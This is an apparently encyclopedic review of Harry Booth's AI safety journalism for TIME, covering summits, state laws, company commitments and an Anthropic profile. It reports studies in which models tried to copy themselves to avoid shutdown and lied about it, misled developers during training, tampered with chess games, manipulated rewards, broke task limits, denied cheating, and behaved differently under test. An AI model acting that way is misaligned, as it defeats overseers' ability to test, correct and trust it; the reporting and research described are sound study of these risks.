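# Harry Booth's reporting on AI safety for TIME

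## First stories at TIME and the Paris summit, 2024 to February 2025

Harry Booth is a reporter in the London bureau of TIME, the American magazine, and has covered artificial intelligence (AI) since about mid-2024. Much of his reporting concerns AI safety: whether companies can control the systems they build, what they have promised to do about the dangers, and what governments will require of them. He has covered the February 2025 intergovernmental summit in Paris, studies of AI models that cheat, and disputes over company promises and state laws, and he wrote a March 2026 cover story on the AI company Anthropic. In July 2026 he reported on an incident in which models made by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

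In November 2025, the host of the podcast The Business of Tech said that Booth, a University of Auckland graduate, had been on TIME's team of AI reporters for 16 months. That puts the start at about July 2024, though Booth's byline appeared in June on *Musk Slams Apple Deal with OpenAI* (2024). TIME's *Harry Booth* page lists stories on subjects other than AI safety, including nuclear fusion, surveillance cameras in Brazil and the future of white-collar work. Booth also published twelve posts in a Substack newsletter between November 2024 and June 2025, many of them pointing readers to new work in TIME.

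### What governments and companies had agreed

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. In 2024 few laws dealt with the risks of those models, so reporters who wanted to hold the companies to account had to rely mainly on the companies' voluntary commitments, which are public safety promises that no law enforces. The main one is the promise to publish a safety framework, a company's plan for managing the risks of its models as they grow more capable.

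Many of the promises date from two summits. At Bletchley Park in England, on 1 and 2 November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed a declaration on the risks and opportunities of frontier AI. The UK government (2023), as host, stressed that both the United States and China had joined. A smaller group discussed safety testing on the second day. The chair's statement from that session, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), lists ten countries, the EU and a number of companies, but not China. Four leading developers agreed at Bletchley to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

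The second summit, which Britain and South Korea hosted mostly online on 21 and 22 May 2024, produced more specific promises. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI of France and Zhipu of China among them. Signatories that had not yet published a safety framework promised to do so before the next summit, in France. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, said the aim was for companies to set thresholds of risk "beyond which they won't release their models".

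Twenty-seven countries and the EU also agreed to develop shared thresholds for "severe" AI risk and to have proposals ready for discussion in France, according to *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul*, the UK government press release that closed the meeting. They gave two examples of what might count as severe: a model that meaningfully helps a non-state group acquire chemical or biological weapons, and a model that evades human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself. The second is close to what researchers call loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside the limits its developer set and the developer can't stop it in time. Chinese officials attended the Seoul meeting, but China did not sign.

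France therefore inherited a summit agenda that included company frameworks, government thresholds, and the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science on AI capabilities and risks led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

### Stories from 2024

Booth's stories between the Seoul and Paris summits are short and rely on announcements, a poll and expert comment. In September 2024, Booth explained why Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was leaving the committee that advises its board on safety and security. OpenAI had formed the committee in May, and its members spent 90 days reviewing the company's safeguards. Their first recommendation was to make safety governance independent, which ruled out a member who also ran the business. The board's chair, Bret Taylor, and several OpenAI experts left the committee with Altman, and Zico Kolter, a machine learning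 professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became the committee's chair.

Most of the story is about why this might not be enough. Booth recounted how OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023 for a lack of candour, then reinstated him after staff and investors revolted. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two directors who resigned in the aftermath, had since argued in the Economist that a formally independent board cannot withstand the profit motive, and that without outside oversight self-regulation "will end up unenforceable". Booth quoted no new interviews, relying on OpenAI's announcement and other people's published statements. He also reported, without comment, that Kolter and the three other members he named all sat on OpenAI's board. This supports the two former directors' argument rather well, because the committee, though now independent of the chief executive, was still part of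 the company it was meant to check.

The next month Booth had an exclusive in TIME on a survey of American teenagers' views on AI, by the pollster YouGov and the Center for Youth and AI, a youth-led advocacy group. They questioned 1,017 people aged 13 to 18 in late July and early August. Booth reported that 80% called it "extremely" or "somewhat" important for lawmakers to address the risks of AI, slightly fewer than said so of access to healthcare and slightly more than said so of social inequality (78%) and climate change (77%). Of those surveyed, 59% were worried about misinformation, 58% about deepfakes and 47% about advanced AI escaping human control.

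The story's opening gives the ranking too much weight. With about a thousand respondents, each of those percentages could be off by two or three points from sampling alone, so the survey cannot really place AI above climate change. Booth warned that the sample was "fairly small" and noted that nobody had asked the teenagers about particular policies. A larger problem is that all four people quoted had helped with the poll: the two founders of the advocacy group, an academic who advised on the analysis, and the president of Encode Justice, another youth group, who advised on the questions. The poll still supports the simpler finding that a large majority of the teenagers thought the subject mattered and nearly half took loss of control seriously.

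Donald Trump's election victory prompted the first of the newsletters, on 10 November. It accompanied an article that Booth and his TIME colleague Tharin Pillay had published two days earlier, *What Donald Trump's Win Means For AI* (Booth and Pillay, 2024), on what the next administration might do. They expected Trump to start by repealing President Biden's executive order on AI, as the Republican platform had promised, which he did in January 2025. They quoted two experts who disagreed about the future of the US AI Safety Institute, the federal body that had agreed to test models with OpenAI and Anthropic. Keegan McBride of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Trump's people would "almost certainly" see it as a drag on innovation, while Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, said most Republicans supported it. Hammond also thought a Trump order might keep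 or even expand the national security parts of Biden's. Days after the repeal, Trump signed an order on removing barriers to American innovation.

The article's passage on the split among Trump's allies matters most for what came next. Elon Musk had long warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence. TIME quoted JD Vance, the incoming vice president, who saw such warnings from industry as a ploy for regulations that would "entrench the tech incumbents". Booth and Pillay left open which view would win.

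### "Inside France's Effort to Shape the Global AI Conversation"

The Paris story went out to newsletter readers on 6 February 2025, four days before the summit opened. It is by far the longest of these early pieces and the first for which Booth drew on a real range of interviews. It is partly a profile of Anne Bouverot, President Macron's special envoy on AI, who was in charge of preparing the summit. Bouverot accepted the unpaid post early in 2024 while finishing a report as co-chair of France's AI Commission. Booth describes a career mostly in telecommunications and technology, in which Bouverot headed the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, and then Morpho, a facial recognition and biometrics firm, before co-founding a nonprofit for responsible AI. Bouverot had earlier done a doctorate in AI, in the early 1990s, but put it aside, assuming the field would not affect society any time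 soon.

Under Bouverot, the "AI Safety Summit" became the "AI Action Summit". Safety was now one of five themes, alongside AI for the public good, the future of work, innovation and culture, and global governance. Sessions ran in parallel, so nobody could attend everything. The agenda left out the possibility of an AI system escaping human control. "There's no evidence of that risk today," Bouverot told Booth. She described Bletchley, held at the height of the excitement over ChatGPT, as "a bit of a science fiction moment". On this account, people had since moved on to the technology's tangible effects, and France changed the summit's focus in response, without having set out to redirect the conversation.

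In July 2024, analysts at the Carnegie Endowment wrote that France was playing down the risks of frontier AI to promote its own vision of AI governance. A commentator at Tech Policy Press likewise saw a deliberate attempt by France to assert its place in the world. Booth's reporting is consistent with this view. France's leading AI company, Mistral, had lobbied alongside the French government for softer rules in the EU's AI Act, and the summit programme included a business event at Station F, the country's largest start-up campus. Andrea Miotti of Control AI, a campaign group concerned with extinction risk, told Booth that the organisers seemed to want "a French industry fair".

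Bouverot did offer two substantial projects. The first was a foundation to fund public datasets, as well as training and smaller models outside the few countries that dominate AI. Half its money would come from governments and the rest equally from industry and philanthropy. Bouverot's example was AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, which learned from a public database that biologists had filled over decades. The second project was a coalition to standardise how companies measure AI's environmental impact. Sasha Luccioni, who leads climate work at Hugging Face, hoped it would get companies and data centres to disclose figures they do not share.

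Luccioni is the only outside source in the story who praises something France was planning. Booth writes that some people welcomed the change as a correction to hype, but the two scholars who represent that view are talking about Bletchley. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute, who attended, called its focus on existential risk "really problematic", and Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face said that such talk drowned out other concerns and gave policymakers little they could act on. Both object to how much attention existential risk received, and neither is quoted as saying that loss of control is impossible or that Paris had found the right balance.

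Several experts feared that safety was losing priority at the Paris summit. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook, read the programme as a signal that France would put no obligations on companies. Bengio accepted the organisers' wish to spread the benefits of AI more widely, but argued that losing control of AI could be severe enough to call for precaution even without a scientific consensus. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI sought a compromise in which countries that receive help with AI would promise to follow good safety practice. He also wanted more Chinese companies to sign the Seoul commitments, where Zhipu was the only Chinese signatory, and some way of checking that companies kept their word.

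Booth divides the space fairly, giving a little over a third of the story to Bouverot's career, reasons and plans, and about as much to the case for worrying about catastrophe. The story presents more evidence for worrying, however. Booth answers the remark that there was no evidence of AI escaping control with two experiments from December 2024. In one, the testing group Apollo Research presented models including OpenAI's o1 and a version of Anthropic's Claude with a fictional threat of shutdown. The models tried and failed to copy themselves to another server, and sometimes lied about it afterwards. In the other, Anthropic and the nonprofit Redwood Research found that a version of Claude strategically misled its developers during training. Booth also shows how fast models were improving, reporting that the best score on a benchmark of real software problems rose from 2% at the start of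 2024 to 71.7% in December.

The experiments do answer Bouverot's sentence as worded. They are evidence that models will attempt such things under test conditions, but they don't establish how likely a real escape would be. Booth says that the Apollo scenario was fictional, but he doesn't say how often the models misbehaved in it or quote any researcher who found the tests unconvincing. A reader who knew only this story would think that the data supported the worried scientists and that the sceptics were objecting only to priorities.

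Booth never states a preference. He writes early on that a turn to immediate harms could do good if the fears are overblown, but could leave the world unprepared if they are not. The ending is less neutral. Bouverot quotes Marie Curie's line that nothing in life is to be feared, only understood, and Booth closes by noting that Curie died of a blood disorder, probably caused by radiation.

The story is thinnest on the earlier summits. Booth credits Bletchley and Seoul with "limited but meaningful" steps and reports that Paris would tidy up existing pledges rather than seek new ones, because Bouverot felt that companies already had plenty. He doesn't mention that in Seoul, companies had promised safety frameworks and governments had promised proposals on severe risk, both in time for the Paris summit. Listing who had delivered would have tested Bouverot's point, as would mentioning that three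 developers had reportedly failed to give the access they promised at Bletchley. The story quotes Anderljung's warning that commitments without follow-up "might just be empty words" but gives no example.

### What happened at the summit

Within a week, events had borne out the story's main concern. The summit's final declaration left out the severe risks that governments had named in Seoul. Vance told the hall, "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity," in what Stanford's institute for human-centred AI identified as the Trump administration's first public speech focused on AI. Macron's message was about investment, and the day before the summit opened he had announced €109 billion of private money for AI infrastructure in France. In *The Paris Summit*, the Brussels think tank EPC welcomed the sum but also thought it grandiose.

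The United States and Britain then refused to sign. According to *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI, a British spokesperson complained that the text lacked practical clarity on governance and did too little about national security. Vance had attacked Europe's "excessive regulation" and warned against working with China. Britain's complaint was closer to Russell's than to Vance's.

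Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the summit a missed opportunity. The week before, Booth had quoted him as saying that AI might surpass people at almost everything by 2026. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, called the summit a setback for managing AI risk worldwide. Others were pleased. Linda Griffin of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told Tech Brew (2025) that world leaders had stopped treating open-source AI as a danger and begun to see openness as part of safety. Booth's story would have been stronger with a view like hers, because she argued for the new direction and was not simply tired of the old one.

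Booth had the direction right, but so had Carnegie's analysts seven months earlier. His story gave little sign of the diplomatic break. He wrote about an argument between a host government and its critics over what belonged on the agenda, and did not mention the declaration or who might sign it. He also left out DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable model had alarmed the American industry in January and, by Tech Brew's account, hung over the whole event, although he had devoted a newsletter to it on 28 January. Booth did report that Trump had repealed and replaced Biden's executive order, but on Vance's approach to the Paris meeting he wrote only, and cautiously, that it was "yet to be seen", though three months earlier he had described in print how Vance regarded warnings about AI risk.

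Wildeford pointed out in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* that the consensus on AI had changed every year since 2022, and he saw no reason to think the new one was permanent. The new consensus held in Washington for at least another year. In February 2026, just before the next summit opened in Delhi, Booth reported that the United States had withheld its support from the second International AI Safety Report.

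## Cheating models, company promises and new laws, February 2025 to February 2026

On 19 February 2025, nine days after the Paris summit opened, TIME (2025) published Booth's exclusive on a chess experiment, *When AI Thinks It Will Lose, It Sometimes Cheats*. Booth's Paris story had described models deceiving their testers without saying how often, but this article gave percentages for how often models cheated.

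### The chess experiment

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the dangerous capabilities of AI systems, asked seven language models to beat Stockfish, a chess engine much stronger than any of them or any human. No model was likely to win by playing well, so the researchers were testing what each would do when it was losing. Each model wrote its reasoning in a text box that the researchers could read. They ran hundreds of trials with each model over about five weeks. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of its trials, by tampering with the game instead of playing it, and succeeded in 6%. DeepSeek's R1 tried in 11% and never succeeded. The other five models never tried without a hint from the researchers.

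This is specification gaming, in which a system meets a task's measured goal in a way its designers did not intend. In one trial, o1-preview wrote that its task was to win against a powerful engine, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game".

Booth, citing the researchers, attributed the cheating to large-scale reinforcement learning. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a text. In reinforcement learning, it then works on problems by trial and error, and developers reward it for results. If the reward depends only on the result, training strengthens whatever methods produced it, including unforeseen shortcuts. "You train them to be relentless," said Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's executive director. Booth applied this to AI agents, which carry out tasks for users. He suggested that an agent trying to book a table at a full restaurant might exploit a weakness in the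 booking system to displace other diners.

The results only partly support this explanation. The two models that cheated unprompted were among the first to use the technique on a large scale, and older models such as GPT-4o needed hints. But o1 and o3-mini, newer reasoning models from OpenAI, did not cheat. Dmitrii Volkov, who led the study, thought OpenAI might have tightened its guardrails, since o1-preview had cheated more often in preliminary tests. That may be right, but seven models that differ in maker, age and safety training cannot show which difference mattered. A proper test would compare versions of one model with and without the reinforcement learning. Palisade Research had the explanation in mind before it started the study. *Help keep AI under human control*, its later fundraising appeal, describes the chess games as a way to investigate that hypothesis.

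The experiment also cannot show how often models cheat in ordinary use, because the researchers chose a task that was almost impossible to do honestly. The word "cheat" is open to question too, since the instruction, as o1-preview quoted it, was to win and did not rule out any method. According to Xataka On's *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess*, TIME published its article before the study was out, and people began disputing the researchers' conclusions almost immediately.

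Booth was more careful than some of his competitors. Morris (2025) told Fortune's readers in *Sore loser* that AI "often resorts to cheating", while Booth's headline said "sometimes", although the headline of his newsletter that day dropped the word. Booth also reported Ladish's warning that the figures were approximate, because developers change their models without telling anyone, and Volkov's that the study probably underestimated R1, whose overloaded servers cut short its thinking time. But the story includes no assessment of the study from anyone outside Palisade. Nor does Booth explain what sort of organisation Palisade is, although it briefs policymakers and he ended the story with Ladish's call for more pressure from government. He also retold the December experiment in which a model tried to copy itself to another server, this time without mentioning that the threat of shutdown was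 fictional.

On 13 May he sent newsletter readers a follow-up, *OpenAI's o3 cheats "more than any other AI model," Palisade Research says*. Its subtitle said the findings cast doubt on attempts to rein in deception. The findings mattered because the clean record of o1 and o3-mini had been the best sign that developers could fix the problem, and o3 was a newer, more capable model from the same company. The testing organisation METR had separately found o3 systematically manipulating its rewards, according to The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI*.

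Stronger evidence came later from Britain's AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers models released in 2026. The institute set cybersecurity tasks with a defined scope and rules, and every model it analysed tried to get round these limits at least some of the time. When a configuration error made a task impossible, one model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's systems. When asked afterwards, models often did not admit to cheating. These results largely answer the objection about unstated rules and support Booth's general warning, but they don't settle the cause. Cheating did not clearly rise or fall with capability, and the institute thought that much depended on each developer's training methods.

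### The California report

Booth also followed what governments would require of AI companies. No comprehensive federal law was in prospect, so much of the attention fell on California. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have forced developers of the largest models to test them for safety, and had asked a group of experts what the state should do instead. Their report came out on 17 June 2025, and Booth covered it for TIME and in a newsletter headed *Unregulated AI Could Pose "Irreversible Harms" California Report Says*.

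The TIME headline is stronger than the report it describes. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) said that without proper safeguards powerful AI could cause severe and "in some cases, potentially irreversible harms". In the body of the report, the next sentence is "Experts disagree on the probability of these risks." Booth kept "potentially" in his story but left out the disagreement. The report also distinguished harms already supported by clear evidence, such as scams and biased decisions, from harms for which the evidence was growing but still unclear, including AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of control. Some experts thought such dangers were decades away, while others thought they could arrive within months. Booth led with nuclear and biological threats and did not mention the distinction. He did quote the report's description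 of the deceptive behaviour seen in tests as "currently benign".

His account of the policy side is better. The group backed no particular bill, but wanted the state to "trust but verify" by using the companies' expertise while finding independent ways to check their claims. It also favoured legal protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. Even this limited agreement was worth reporting, because one of the group's three leaders, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had been a prominent opponent of SB 1047. Scott Singer, a lead writer, told Booth that the group had avoided divisive ideas from that bill, such as a compulsory shutdown mechanism.

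All three people Booth quoted on the findings had worked on the report, just as everyone he quoted on the 2024 poll of teenagers had helped with that poll. Critics were easy to find. The Internet Governance Project's *A Review of the Draft Report of the California Working Group* (2025) had welcomed the March draft as a retreat from the panic of 2023, but found "a whiff" of that year's fears in the line about irreversible harms.

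### Google and the Seoul commitments

On 29 August TIME published another exclusive, about an open letter in which 60 UK lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments it had signed in Seoul. The campaign group PauseAI UK organised the letter, and its volunteers emailed politicians asking them to sign. The signatories came from many parties and included Des Browne, a former defence secretary. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63 signatories, of whom 14 are MPs, 22 sit in the House of Lords and 27 belong to the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

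Google had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model on 25 March without a detailed account of its safety tests. It published a short document 22 days later and added 17 pages on specific evaluations on 28 April. A Google executive had explained the delay by calling the release "experimental", but by then the company had offered the model to all its free users. This was already known by August, since Fortune (2025) had reported the missing document on 9 April.

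The case that Google broke its word is arguable on timing and stronger on outside testing. The signatories to the Seoul commitments promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks, but the passages quoted in the letter set no deadline. Computer Weekly had pointed out at the time that companies could also withhold details that were commercially sensitive or would increase risk. Google had also promised to disclose how governments, if any, were involved, but when journalists asked whether Britain's AI Security Institute had tested the model, it would not say.

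Google replied that it was "fulfilling our public commitments". Its spokesperson said that its models, including Gemini 2.5, underwent rigorous checks "as part of our development process", including by the British institute. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reported much the same statement in Fortune that day. Google also told Booth that it had given the institute the model only after releasing it.

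This is the most valuable fact in the story, and it makes the official statement look rather misleading. Few readers would take "development process" to include a government test that began after the public had the model. Leading developers had also agreed at Bletchley to give governments access before release. Yet Booth put the admission halfway down the story and did not compare it with the statement he had quoted two paragraphs earlier.

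Booth was fair to Google in other ways. He noted that Elon Musk's company xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, a model it released in July, and that OpenAI had taken 22 days to publish one for its Deep Research tool. Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, told him that the group had chosen Google because DeepMind's headquarters are in London. Booth, like Nolan, makes a small error in dating the Seoul summit to February 2024. The UK government published *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 21 May.

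Miller concluded that "voluntary commitments are just not working" and that Britain needed real regulation. The government had promised regulation before the 2024 election, but by February 2025 it had reportedly delayed its plans in order to stay closer to the Trump administration. California regulated AI before Britain did.

### Who California's whistleblower law protects

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first law of its kind in the United States. It covers models that take more than 10^26 computing operations to train (Greenberg Traurig, *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, 2025). Developers must publish a safety framework,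 send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents. They must also post a report before they make a new frontier model available (Mayer Brown, 2025), a step Google had skipped with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Booth's 8 October explainer for TIME focused on whistleblowers. He began with OpenAI, which until May 2024 had made departing staff agree never to criticise the company if they wanted to keep their vested shares. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, believing this would cost him millions of dollars. OpenAI dropped the terms once they became public, and Sam Altman denied knowing about them, though leaked documents appeared to carry his signature. In an open letter in June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for stronger legal protection.

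Ordinary whistleblower laws cover reports of illegal activity, but much of what worries AI researchers is legal. SB 53 bars companies from stopping employees who are responsible for assessing risks from reporting a "catastrophic" risk, which Booth defined as one that endangers 50 lives or causes $1 billion in damage. These employees can go to the attorney general, regulators or their own managers, and can also report breaches of the act. They need "reasonable cause" to believe that the danger exists.

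Booth's sources found two main gaps in the law. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, said that it would not cover serious harms below the catastrophic threshold. Lawrence Lessig of Harvard, who had advised the group for free, wanted a "good faith" standard, so that engineers would not have to judge the strength of their evidence as a lawyer would. The law applies that easier standard only to anonymous reports made inside large AI companies.

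Booth gives a single clause to the gap that other critics stressed. SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains. An engineer in another department would not clearly qualify, nor would a contractor. Newsom's own expert group had wanted to protect all employees, contractors and third parties, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. Booth had covered that group's report in June, so he was well placed to notice how much narrower the law was. His opening claim that SB 53 offers "the legal shield that insiders have long demanded" is too generous. LawAI's verdict of partial success seems about right, because the law greatly widened the range of problems that covered employees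 can report.

### Booth's own views

Booth rarely gives opinions in print, but he gave some in an interview with The Business of Tech in November 2025. By the host's account, he was measured about AI's effect on jobs. Translators he had interviewed still had work, but they now corrected machine output, at lower rates and often no faster than translating from scratch. He also cited a study in which software engineers believed AI tools had made them 20% faster when they were actually 20% slower.

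He was more impressed by the trend in AI agents. The length of task they could complete alone had been doubling every four to seven months, and he suggested that they could manage a full working day by 2027 if this continued. The forecast has proved slightly cautious, since by late 2026 the strongest models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. For 2026 he planned to watch whether that trend held, whether new training methods and greater computing power kept producing gains, and whether the supply of chips and electricity could keep up. He saw energy as the industry's next bottleneck, although he thought the footprint of a single prompt was tiny. He also planned to watch whether efforts to make AI safer and more transparent could move as fast as the technology. His first two safety stories of the new year both relate to this question.

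### Counting harms

In *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, Booth (2026) used the AI Incident Database, to which volunteers submit news reports of things that have gone wrong. Incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and there were more in the first ten months of 2025 than in all of 2024. He broke the figures down with the tracker described in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, which uses a language model to sort the incidents by type and severity. Reports of people using AI maliciously, mostly for scams and disinformation, had grown eightfold since 2022. Reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025. Since 2023, deepfake video had featured in more incidents than self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation combined.

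Booth acknowledges that part of the rise in these data reflects greater press attention, that many harms never reach the news and that nobody had fully validated the automated sorting. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* notes that there is no agreed standard for a serious incident, and the database's totals for past years keep changing.

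A more basic problem is that the database's editors merge all reports of an event into one entry, whatever its size. Booth mentions an estimate that xAI's Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour around the turn of the year, but an episode like that could count as a single entry, the same as one botched scam. Some of the material involves no victims. The database archives Booth's chess story, and the OECD's *AI Cheating Behavior in Chess Experiments* (2025), from a separate monitor, classed the experiment as an incident or hazard while acknowledging that it had caused no direct harm. Booth gives growth rates without totals and doesn't adjust for the rising number of AI users. His figures are good evidence that the mix of reported problems had shifted towards deliberate misuse, but weaker evidence of how much harm AI was doing.

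### The United States and the second International AI Safety Report

On 3 February 2026, the day the second International AI Safety Report came out, TIME published Booth's story that the United States had declined to back it. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report, confirmed this, saying that American officials had commented on earlier versions but would not sign the final one. The Department of Commerce, which had been named on the first report, did not respond to Booth.

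The refusal remains unexplained. Booth offered two possibilities: that the administration objected to the contents, or that it was simply withdrawing from international agreements, as it had from the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization that January. He did not choose between them, although his line that the home of the leading developers had "walked away from international efforts" suggests the second. The American absence was newsworthy, but Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview published the same day, does not mention it.

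Booth called the US refusal to back the report "largely symbolic", which is fair. Countries backed the report by nominating advisers and did not have to endorse its findings. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) states that 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a representative, while the independent experts had full discretion over the content. The US absence therefore weakened the report's claim to a worldwide consensus but did not change the science.

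Booth focused on the 220-page report's findings about capabilities and catastrophic misuse. Bengio told him that progress had not slowed, whatever the headlines suggested. The report found that AI systems matched or beat experts on tests relevant to biological weapons, and cited strong evidence that criminals and state-backed hackers were using them. Booth left out the sections on job losses and emotional harm to users, which Transformer mentioned. This time he did quote a sceptic, the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, who had dismissed talk of existential danger as "complete B.S.", but he used the quotation to introduce the report's claim that experts were converging.

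The finding closest to Booth's earlier work was that models were learning to game safety tests. Bengio said they behaved differently in tests than in use, and that their written reasoning showed this was "not a coincidence". A year earlier, Palisade had caught o1-preview partly because the model wrote down what it was doing. If models recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts, regulators learn much less from a good result, and the reports that SB 53 now requires companies to publish depend on such results.

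## The Anthropic cover story and the dispute over disclosure, March 2026

On 11 March 2026, five weeks after his story on the International AI Safety Report, Booth published his first TIME cover story, a profile of Anthropic that he wrote with his colleague Billy Perrigo. It ran online under the headline *The Most Disruptive Company in the World*. Most of Booth's earlier safety stories relied on documents, announcements and a few interviews, but for this one he reported from inside a frontier AI company.

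In *Behind my first TIME cover*, Booth told newsletter readers how the story came about. In February he spent three days at Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters and held nearly a dozen interviews with executives and researchers to learn how the company was using Claude to develop more powerful successors. Then a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon escalated, and he and Perrigo called Defense Department officials and people familiar with both sides of the talks. Booth thanked Anthropic's press contact by name for "a willingness to provide deep access".

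The profile relies almost entirely on Anthropic's own staff for its account of the research. Its account of the dispute draws on both sides, although several of the sources are anonymous.

### Claude and the next Claude

The profile opens in a hotel room in Santa Clara, California, in February 2025. Five Anthropic employees had just learned that a controlled trial of a forthcoming model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, suggested it could help terrorists make biological weapons. They tipped a bed on its side to use as a desk and spent hours on the results. Anthropic held the model back for ten days, until it was sure the release was safe. Logan Graham, who leads the team, remembered it as "a fun and interesting day". The anecdote comes from Anthropic, and Booth and Perrigo don't explain what convinced the company that the release was safe or cite anyone outside it who checked.

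By early 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, according to TIME (2026). Much of its growth came from Claude Code, an agent that can open a user's files, run programs and write software. Annualised revenue from Claude Code passed $1 billion at the end of 2025 and $2.5 billion by February. Anthropic's researchers also used it, and Claude wrote 70% to 90% of the code used to develop future models. One researcher described a colleague who ran six copies of Claude, each managing 28 more, all working on experiments at the same time.

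Recursive self-improvement is the term researchers use for an AI system improving itself, with each improvement speeding up the next. They fear that progress could become too fast for people to supervise, which is one way people might lose control of AI. People still directed the research at Anthropic, but Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, thought that fully automated AI research could be as little as a year away. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team that looks for mismatches between Claude's behaviour and human values, called self-improvement in the broad sense "a present phenomenon".

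This is good evidence that Anthropic relied heavily on Claude, but weaker evidence of how much faster its research was going. A model could write most of the code without speeding up discovery much if the slow part is deciding which experiments to run, and Booth and Perrigo acknowledge that Claude lacked its overseers' judgement. Their most striking figure, that Claude was 427 times faster than people at "some key tasks", comes from Anthropic's internal benchmarks. They don't name the tasks, so readers can't tell what the figure means.

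They warn that talk of automated research is useful to companies that need to raise billions. They also write that some experts doubt full automation will happen, but they don't name any. The only outside expert they quote on the subject is Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, who was alarmed that companies were even trying. Booth's earlier stories on the California report and the chess experiment also relied on insiders.

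The profile is more persuasive about what might go wrong. After Hubinger made small changes to Claude's training, the resulting models expressed a desire for world domination and tried to cripple Anthropic's safety measures. "The models are getting better at hiding things," he said. Yoshua Bengio had told Booth much the same in February. Claude's growing role in research makes the problem worse, because a model with undetected faults could pass them on to the models it helps train.

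### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework dating from 2023, committed the company to pause development of a model if it could not guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Anthropic had cited the policy as evidence that it would put safety ahead of commercial pressure. In late February 2026, the company dropped the binding commitment, a change TIME was first to report.

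Kaplan told TIME it had been "naive" to expect a clear line between safe and dangerous models. He also said it made no sense to bind Anthropic alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the new version, the company promises to disclose more about its safety testing and to match or surpass its competitors' efforts. It will "delay" development only if its leaders believe both that Anthropic is ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

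Booth and Perrigo concluded that the change left Anthropic "far less constrained by its own safety policies". They were right, and the policy's wording supports a harsher reading. Anthropic's own leaders judge whether the conditions for a delay apply, and if they decide that a rival is ahead, the company need not delay, however dangerous its model seems. Earlier in the profile, Booth and Perrigo reported that Anthropic asks job applicants whether they would give up the value of their shares if the company withheld a model it could not guarantee was safe. They did not point out how awkward that question is given the new policy.

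The profile notes that Anthropic gave up its promise to pause in the same week that it refused to give way to the Pentagon, and asks what other compromises the company might make. This is the most useful part of the profile for readers of Booth's earlier work. In August 2025 he had reported that Google was accused of breaking a voluntary commitment, and Anthropic showed that a company could also rewrite one.

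### The Pentagon contract

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. Only Anthropic's covered classified work from the start. That autumn the Pentagon asked to broaden the contract to allow "all lawful use" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to loosen many of its restrictions but kept two, which barred Claude from controlling fully autonomous weapons and from conducting mass surveillance of Americans.

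Anthropic had no objection in principle to autonomous weapons, but thought Claude was too unreliable to choose targets without a person involved. On surveillance, it believed privacy law had fallen behind. The American government can buy huge commercial datasets about its citizens. Each may be harmless by itself, but AI could combine them into detailed files on people's politics, friendships and sex lives. Booth and Perrigo add in parentheses that Anthropic did not object to the lawful surveillance of foreigners by the same methods. They should have given this more space, because it affects most of the world's population.

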